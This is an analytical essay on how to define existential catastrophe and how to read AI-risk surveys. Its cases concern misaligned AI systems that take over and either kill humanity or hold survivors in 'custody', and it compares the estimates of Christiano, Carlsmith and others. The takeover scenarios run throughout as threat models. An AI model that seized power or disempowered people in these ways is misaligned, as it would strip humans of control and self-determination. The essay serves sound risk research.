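In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His three kinds of existential catastrophe are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The dystopia is "locked into a terrible form", which doesn't describe a pleasant Earth under AI rule. But *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord says that locking in the current state of civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it. He concedes that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe for "merely being far short of optimal".

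### One star among four billion galaxies

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that leaves humanity one star out of four billion galaxies. If free humans would have settled all of those galaxies, at 100 billion stars each, they would have had 4 × 10^20 stars. Custody would permanently limit them to one, so the example would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and everyone lived well.

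Many people wouldn't call human survival under AI custody doom. Nesov's essay *Levels of Doom* suggests that this is because many already feel both disempowered and fine. He distinguishes extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", in which humans get the resources and freedom to become as capable as the AIs if they want to. People who expect disempowerment to be comfortable may see little difference between it and eutopia.

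The calculation counts stars, though, and converting stars into value requires a moral theory. If value is proportional to resources, as on the total view, almost all value is lost under custody. If existing people's welfare instead rises logarithmically with resources, as in the earlier example, living in custody rather than dying is worth as much as 27 tenfold increases in resources. Going from one star to 4 × 10^20 adds fewer than 21 more, so L is about 0.43, which isn't obviously a "drastic" loss.

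Bostrom has another argument that relies less on any one theory. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they have reason to preserve their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Survivors in custody might learn what is valuable but be unable to act on it. This is a loss on presentism too, though it can't be larger than what existing people would have gained by acting on it.

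### Greaves's survey of definitions

Greaves compares several ways to define existential catastrophe. Defining it as premature extinction excludes custody. Defining it as an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value includes custody but may be too broad. For example, helping someone across the road could change who is born and so lead, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. The help would then count as an existential catastrophe, which Greaves finds arguably a little strange.

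She prefers a definition based on expected value. An event qualifies if

(value expected now − value expected given the event) > α × (value expected now − value expected given immediate, painless extinction)

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

"Given the event" can be read in two ways. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out years later, their expectations for the future collapse, so on an ordinary reading the discovery would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. The discovery doesn't make the dictatorship permanent, so the catastrophe was the original takeover. Likewise, custody begins when humans permanently lose control, even if they spend centuries hoping to regain it.

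Greaves finds that definitions in terms of potential work only if "potential" means expected value. If it meant the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would destroy no potential, because the best future could still happen. Strictly speaking, even extinction would destroy none, since a quantum fluctuation might put humanity back together. Ord also considers defining potential as the value to expect if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because humanity isn't expected to act well, so this definition excludes them.

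The last option is to use purely descriptive conditions. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that this might have advantages, and one possible reason is that some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. Greaves isn't persuaded, but she adds one descriptive condition, permanence. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that from extinction, but it would be over by 2200. Requiring a permanent loss excludes this case and keeps attention on the dangers people worry about.

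The definition of custody is largely descriptive, so people with different moral views could agree that custody had happened and still disagree about how bad it was.

### Extinction as the yardstick

Greaves stresses that her test picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad, which person-affecting views may deny. Without that assumption, her formula gives odd results. If someone holds a person-affecting view and thinks, like Epicurus, that death harms nobody, then painless extinction is no loss. The right-hand side is zero, so any permanent loss qualifies, however trivial. For someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement because of what humans do to animals, the right-hand side is negative. Without the permanence condition, even an event that changes nothing would then be an existential catastrophe.

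Under presentism, extinction deprives existing people of the rest of their lives, so the formula works but gives different results. It is close to a minimum value for L, except that its benchmark is the future that people now expect, which already includes some risk of a takeover. The table uses the funder's figures from the previous section, a 30% chance of takeover and a 25% chance that a takeover ends in extinction.

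| View | L | Share of expected value lost in custody | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, free humans settle space | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | Yes |
| Total view, free humans stay on Earth and live equally well | 0 | 0 | No |
| Average view, good custody | 0.5 | 0.38 | No |
| Presentism, ordinary lifespans, 35% die | 0.35 | 0.23 | No |
| Presentism, free humans cure ageing, nobody dies | 0.97 | 0.96 | Yes |

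These answers are the same whether α is 50% or 90%. The choice of α matters more if the AI's own minds have value. If its civilisation would be worth 30% as much as a human one, a takeover loses about 62% of expected value on the total view, whether or not people survive. Custody and extinction by AI would then both count as existential catastrophes if α is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

Greaves thinks that people who don't regard extinction as very bad will probably still want a term that covers permanent totalitarian rule. They need a different standard for measuring loss, and the right one depends on why they don't think extinction is so bad. Someone whose reason is concern for animals, for example, could measure losses against the value of human lives alone.

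### Whether the definition assumes an impersonal view

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field's main definitions rest on total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, which here means the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living. They point out that Bostrom's framework classes both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life on Earth without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. Under this framework, humanity could apparently cause an existential catastrophe just by becoming convinced that it has no reason to create more happy people and staying on Earth.

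The charge is largely right about Bostrom's 2013 paper. To judge how serious a risk is, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. He calls these simplifying assumptions and says they could be relaxed, but they are close to the total view. The field's history also supports the charge. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres describe the field's first wave as built on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

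Ord's wording is harder to fault. Cremer and Kemp accept that it is neutral in theory but object that his examples are not. For instance, he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality may not see why it would be one. They also object to the order of his plan, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends a long period reflecting on what its potential is, because nobody can tell which events threaten that potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that this matters less for an event like an asteroid strike, which would remove options that are plausibly good on many views. Comfortable custody is a much harder case because people disagree about whether the options it removes were worth having.

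Defenders of the definition can reply that many moral theories can supply their own account of potential. In a 2019 talk, Ord gave five reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. They don't all apply equally to custody:

| Reason | How custody compares with extinction |
|---|---|
| Harm to people alive now | Far less bad if few people die |
| Loss of the future | Depends on the moral theory |
| Failing past generations | Less bad, since poems, temples and traditions can survive |
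| Humanity's lack of prudence and patience | Equally bad, since building the AI was just as reckless |
| Losing the only known beings who can understand the universe and shape its future | People can still understand it but can't shape much |

Cremer and Kemp object that such reasons show why different theories should care about extinction, but not why most of what matters lies in the distant future. Their objection is stronger when applied to custody, because the wide agreement that extinction would be terrible is based partly on the deaths and the destruction of heritage, and custody may involve neither.

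Torres's classification of views on extinction separates these sources of badness. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that going extinct involves. On "further-loss views", the absence of humans afterwards is bad too. On "pro-extinctionist views", that absence is better than humanity's continued existence, though most supporters oppose killing anyone to bring it about. Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, on which peaceful custody with ordinary lifespans would be far less bad than a massacre.

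Further-loss views differ on how bad custody is. If the loss that matters is the welfare of people who could have filled the galaxies, custody loses nearly all of it. If it is unfinished science, the arts or the memory of the dead, people on one planet could preserve a great deal. So someone can agree with Parfit that the last 1% of deaths would make an enormous difference and still think custody is much less bad than extinction.

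Another reply to Cremer and Kemp is that putting two outcomes under one label doesn't rank them as equally bad. Bostrom says an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition, since one might prevent another that would have been worse. But he also says in the same paper that the kinds of existential catastrophe without extinction are "of comparable seriousness" to it. That judgement does rank them, and it comes from the assumptions about adding up lives. The reply works even less well for Greaves's definition, because calling custody an existential catastrophe in her sense means it loses at least a fraction α of what extinction would lose.

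Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures. This would stop researchers from hiding moral judgements in probability estimates. But the study of risk might then leave out a bloodless takeover, which is neither an extinction nor a catastrophe with many deaths. It would be better to estimate the probability of custody separately and leave open how bad it would be.

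### A presentist definition

A presentist could define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys more than half the expected value of the remaining lives of people alive now. The table compares this definition with Bostrom's, as applied by someone who accepts the total view and expects free humans to settle space. Everyone is assumed to have 40 good years left unless stated otherwise.

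| Event | Total view | Presentism |
|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and fills space with unconscious machines | Counts | Counts |
| A takeover kills 90% of people and leaves the rest in custody | Counts | Counts |
| Comfortable custody, nobody dies early | Counts | Drops out |
| Everyone becomes infertile but lives well | Counts | Drops out |
| Humanity stays on Earth forever | Counts | Drops out |
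| A war kills 99% of people, but survivors rebuild | Doesn't count | Comes in |
| A cure for ageing comes 80 years late | Doesn't count | Comes in if people had a good enough chance of getting it in time |

The last row is Bostrom's own idea. He noted in 2002 that if "desirable" refers especially to people now alive, then reaching a posthuman future smoothly but 80 years late would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left open whether to define it that way. If a cure would give people 1,400 years instead of 40, losing a chance of just over 3% of getting it in time would halve their expected years of life, which is enough to count as an existential disaster. Custody without the cure would count as one again, for the same reason.

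This definition also changes what counts as permanent. An AI that ruled for a century and then handed back power would have ruled for the rest of nearly everyone's life, so under presentism its rule would differ little from rule that lasts forever. The same event could also count as an existential catastrophe for one generation and not for another, because each would measure it against its own remaining years. Greaves already accepts that whether an event counts can depend on who is judging it and when, so this isn't a decisive objection.

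A more practical difficulty is deciding how much loss counts as an existential catastrophe. If free humans would have settled space and the AI's own minds have little value, then on the total view most disasters destroy either almost none or almost all of the potential value, so a threshold of 50% usually gives the same answer as one of 90%. On presentism, the loss rises steadily with each death, so a takeover that kills 49% of people is hardly different from one that kills 51%. A presentist would probably learn more from an estimate of how many years of life people would lose in a takeover than from the probability of an existential catastrophe.

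## Which view AI risk estimates assume

Most published estimates of AI risk give the probability of an event without estimating how bad it would be. But choosing the event already involves a judgement about what matters. A forecaster who counts only deaths gives no weight to AI custody in which nobody dies, while one who adds the probabilities of extinction and disempowerment gives it as much weight as the death of everyone. The best-known figures measure at least four different events, and people often quote them side by side.

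### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

In October 2023, researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues received a survey about the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant saw at most one version.

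| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version received higher estimates than the first. It should have received lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

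Whether an outcome counts as "similarly permanent and severe" also depends partly on the respondent's moral views. A total utilitarian who thinks custody loses almost as much value as extinction should include it in the estimate, while a presentist who thinks comfortable custody is far milder should leave it out. The two could expect the same future, give different answers, and both be answering the question correctly.

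Later accounts often omit disempowerment. Even the survey's own results are captioned as estimates of the probability "that AI causes human extinction". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise reports the mean of 14.4% as an "extinction risk".

Two studies from 2026 reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a public event at Harvard before it began, but the audience had chosen to attend, and the wording was slightly different. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question word for word to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written, so their agreement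 adds little evidence about the risk. Their agreement also provides no evidence about how bad custody would be.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Some readers pointed out that people who attend such a meeting already tend to think the risk is high.

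This question didn't mention severity, but some attendees' comments show that they applied their own standard for it. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but added that disempowerment "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third excluded futures in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that shares many of their values.

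### Lost value

Other surveys are directly about the value of the future. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated the chance that its overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%. The survey's organiser wrote on the EA Forum that losing one galaxy wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, but losing 10% of the reachable ones clearly would. By that standard, AI custody that confined humans to Earth would far exceed the threshold for existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

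One reader was unsure whether "drastically less" referred to relative or absolute value, since 0.1% of a practically infinite future is still practically infinite. The organiser meant a large relative loss, which L also measures.

Another survey from around the same time used Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, and its 75 respondents gave a median estimate of only 10%. It covered the misuse of AI as well as accidents, so its figure should have been higher. One of its organisers suggested that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition. The survey with the higher median also had a larger share of respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are unusually pessimistic, while the one with the lower median offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%.

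Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI separates the event from its value more clearly. He first estimated the chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, then put the probability that this would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. His overall estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The 95% is his confidence that disempowerment would destroy most of the future's value, not the share it would destroy, so it is not an estimate of L.

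### Deaths alone

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the risk of extinction alone, so their figures don't include AI takeovers that kill no one. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and 3% among AI experts.

The difference between that 3% and the 5% in the 2023 survey can't be read as researchers' seeing a 2% chance of disempowerment, because the two groups answered at different times and by different methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

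The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, whose signatories include many leading AI researchers, gives no probability. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority and doesn't mention disempowerment. That omission is little evidence of what the signatories think of custody, since a short statement meant to attract many signatures would likely name the outcome that everyone agrees is terrible.

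*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement alongside an estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. That description could cover either a war that killed a billion people or a takeover that killed nobody.

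Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence uses "doom" for the risk of immediate universal death. Bostrom also allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 30% chance of takeover becomes about a 15% probability of doom under Greenblatt's estimates. In this paper, the measure does follow from a moral view. The paper adopts the person-affecting perspective, which Bostrom associates with individual mortality, while he associates existential risk with the impersonal perspective.

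### Takeover alone

Paul Christiano published a breakdown of his own estimates in 2023 because people kept confusing them.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover (part of the 20%) | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. He wrote that a takeover needn't kill anyone and might not even lead to an objectively terrible future, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. He also warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46% directly below its sentence about extinction risk. It adds that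 definitions of "doom" vary, but a reader could easily conclude that he put the probability of extinction at nearly a half.

His warning in November 2026 was also about takeover. In lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of one within three years. He described AI systems that "call the shots" and humans powerless to stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him putting the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a figure for the coming year alone.

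Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but added that even if they didn't, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". This reason for thinking custody is very bad doesn't depend on unborn people or distant galaxies. Someone who cares mainly about existing people could accept it, as long as those people care a great deal about governing themselves.

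He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which Gibbs (2026) used as the headline of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The subtitle of *Driverless*, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than the quoted remarks. If a takeover has a 50% chance of happening and kills half of people, each person has about a 25% chance of dying in it. That could well be higher than the chance of dying from any other single cause, but it is still below 50%.

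### What a merged estimate implies

Suppose the funder from the earlier example uses these estimates to choose between two safety projects. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance of takeover, and a 25% chance that a takeover ends in extinction. Option A makes takeovers less likely, and option B makes them less deadly.

| Estimate | Now | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment | 30% | 29% | 30% |
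| Extinction alone | 7.5% | 7.25% | 4.5% |

A funder's choice of which figure to reduce can imply a value for L even if the funder has never thought about population ethics. One who tries to reduce the merged figure will always choose A, as if L were 1, and one who tries to reduce only the risk of extinction will choose B, as if L were 0.

The people who write merged questions may not have thought about it either. A survey has room for only a few questions, and including disempowerment saves the organisers from explaining what happens to survivors. Convenience explains the wording at least as well as a belief that L is close to 1.

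Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research are better evidence because they address decisions. He says that, on typical worldviews, the chance of extinction given takeover should hardly affect what people do, and neither should whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation. He adds that the future would probably be much less good even if people survived, partly because of what would happen to the resources of the universe. Someone in the discussion of Christiano's 2023 estimates similarly said that whether the probability of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90% does matter, but not very much to that person's priorities.

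On the total view, the remark follows from an L near 1. A presentist might still agree with it, because preventing a takeover could be the best available project even if a takeover would kill only a quarter of people. There may also be few good ways to make a takeover less deadly.

The remark fails for a presentist when the choice is close. Suppose $1 billion could either cut the risk of takeover by 0.01 percentage points or buy mosquito nets that save 250,000 lives. If a takeover would kill 25% of eight billion people, the work on AI saves 200,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the nets. If it would kill 90%, the work on AI saves 720,000, more than the nets. A total utilitarian who expects free humans to settle space would fund the work on AI in both cases. So Greenblatt's "typical worldviews" probably include a good deal of concern for the long-term future, at least among the people he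 was writing for.

### "Doom" and "x-risk"

A small poll on the EA Forum points in the other direction. Its organiser listed outcomes ranging from a suffering catastrophe to greater inequality and asked respondents for the mildest one they would still call doom. One outcome was a bloodless takeover in which the AI keeps humans from settling space but human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. One who did count this takeover cited the large loss of long-term value.

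The 21 volunteers aren't a representative sample, but it is still surprising that so few readers of a forum known for its interest in the far future chose the broader definition. One reason may be that "doom" ordinarily suggests something violent or miserable. A total utilitarian could avoid the word for a pleasant Earth under AI rule, even while thinking that this outcome loses nearly all of the future's potential value.

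Existential risk ("x-risk") includes comfortable custody by Bostrom's definition, but many people leave that outcome out of their P(doom), or probability of doom. Nesov points out that this misleads people, since a P(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he also forecasts that existential catastrophe is much more likely than doom in this narrower sense. He thinks survivors are unlikely to suffer as farmed animals do, since animals suffer as a side effect of being useful and a superintelligence would have no use for humans.

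Nesov illustrates the problem with an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put x-risk at 0–10%. If Mann meant extinction, many people would agree with him. If he meant Bostrom's definition, he was at least 90% confident that humanity would keep most of its potential, which is a much bolder claim. Nesov suspects that people sometimes defend a low P(doom) when they would struggle to defend a low x-risk.

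Several commenters thought Bostrom had chosen the wrong word, arguing that a war is "existential" for a country if it could destroy the country, not if it merely limits future growth. One found it absurd to group missing out on resources people don't have yet with everyone's immediate and violent death. Another wanted to reserve "x-risk" for extinction and use "doom" for surviving badly. Nesov replied that people who expect very different futures still need shared definitions. He recommended that anyone who gives an estimate also say how they treat permanent disempowerment.

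Academic usage varies too. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses "existential risk" for extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. By this definition, people who marry, follow football and work if they want to under AI rule have probably survived. Cappelen and colleagues say their choice of terms doesn't affect their arguments, except that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. If most takeovers end in comfortable custody, the stricter notion could leave out most of the risk that a broader one would count.

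### Recomputing the Summit's 25%

We can adjust a merged estimate for a given L. Suppose that all of the Summit's median of 25% is the chance of an AI takeover and that Greenblatt's split holds, with a 25% chance of extinction given takeover and 35% of people dying otherwise. On presentism with ordinary lifespans, L is 0.35, so the risk is

25% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 13%

This is a measure of loss in extinction-equivalents. It means that, on this view, the risk is as bad as a 13% chance of everyone dying. Other assumptions give other figures:

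| View | L | The 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, free humans settle space | Almost 1 | 25% |
| Presentism, free humans cure ageing, nobody dies in custody | 0.97 | 24% |
| Average view, good custody, no AI minds | 0.5 | 16% |
| Presentism, ordinary lifespans, 35% die in custody | 0.35 | 13% |
| Presentism, ordinary lifespans, nobody dies in custody | 0 | 6% |

The lowest figure is a quarter of the highest, although every row has the same chance of takeover and the same chance of extinction.

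The 13% is a rough estimate. The Summit's question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Greenblatt's split is also a rough guess, and it excludes AIs that gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deal. If people lose control gradually, fewer of them may die. The calculation also applies one person's split to a group's median, and people who think takeover is likely may have different views about how deadly it would be. Applying the same split to the mean of 34% gives about 17%.

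Under presentism, the date of extinction also matters. Many people alive now will have died by 2100 whatever AI does, so extinction in 2090 would be far less bad than extinction next year. A presentist who expects a late takeover should use a figure well below 13%.

### The same forecast and different numbers

Suppose Mira and Tom both put the probability of an AI takeover at 30% and both accept Greenblatt's split. Mira's P(doom) is 30% because she counts any permanent loss of control, while Tom's is 7.5% because he counts only extinction. They could argue about how hard it is to align AI without realizing that they expect the same outcomes.

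The opposite mistake is also possible. If Tom reported the expected share of people who die, his figure would match Mira's 30% only if he put the chance of takeover at about 58%. They would then seem to agree, although he would think a takeover nearly twice as likely as she does.

A commenter on Christiano's 2023 estimates cited Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The commenter's own figures were 60% and 10%. The commenter's P(doom) was five times Buterin's, but they almost agreed about extinction by 2050. The rest of the difference in P(doom) could come from their views on later extinction, on custody or on what counts as doom.

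### A clearer set of questions

A better survey would ask each person for the forecasts separately and leave the moral judgement until last:

1. How likely is it that misaligned AI systems will take over by a given date, against their makers' intentions?
2. If they do, how likely is it that no humans will survive?
3. If some humans survive, what share of the people alive at the time will die in the takeover?
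4. How long and how well will survivors live, can they have children, and how much of the reachable universe will they keep?
5. If the only alternative to certain custody were a gamble between extinction and a human-directed future, how high a chance of extinction would you accept?

The answer to the last question is the respondent's own L, at least if they rank gambles by expected value. Readers who disagree with that value could still use the forecasts with their own L.

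The same people should answer all the questions. Respondents to the 2023 survey were randomly assigned different versions, and loss of control came out as more likely than the broader event that includes it. Estimating the chance of custody by subtracting one group's answer from another's might therefore give a negative number.

A short survey could ask only for the chance of an AI takeover and the expected share of people who would die in one. A total utilitarian needs little more than the first estimate if free humans would settle space. A presentist who expects ordinary lifespans can approximate the expected loss reasonably well by multiplying the two, as long as survivors would live about as well as they would have without a takeover.
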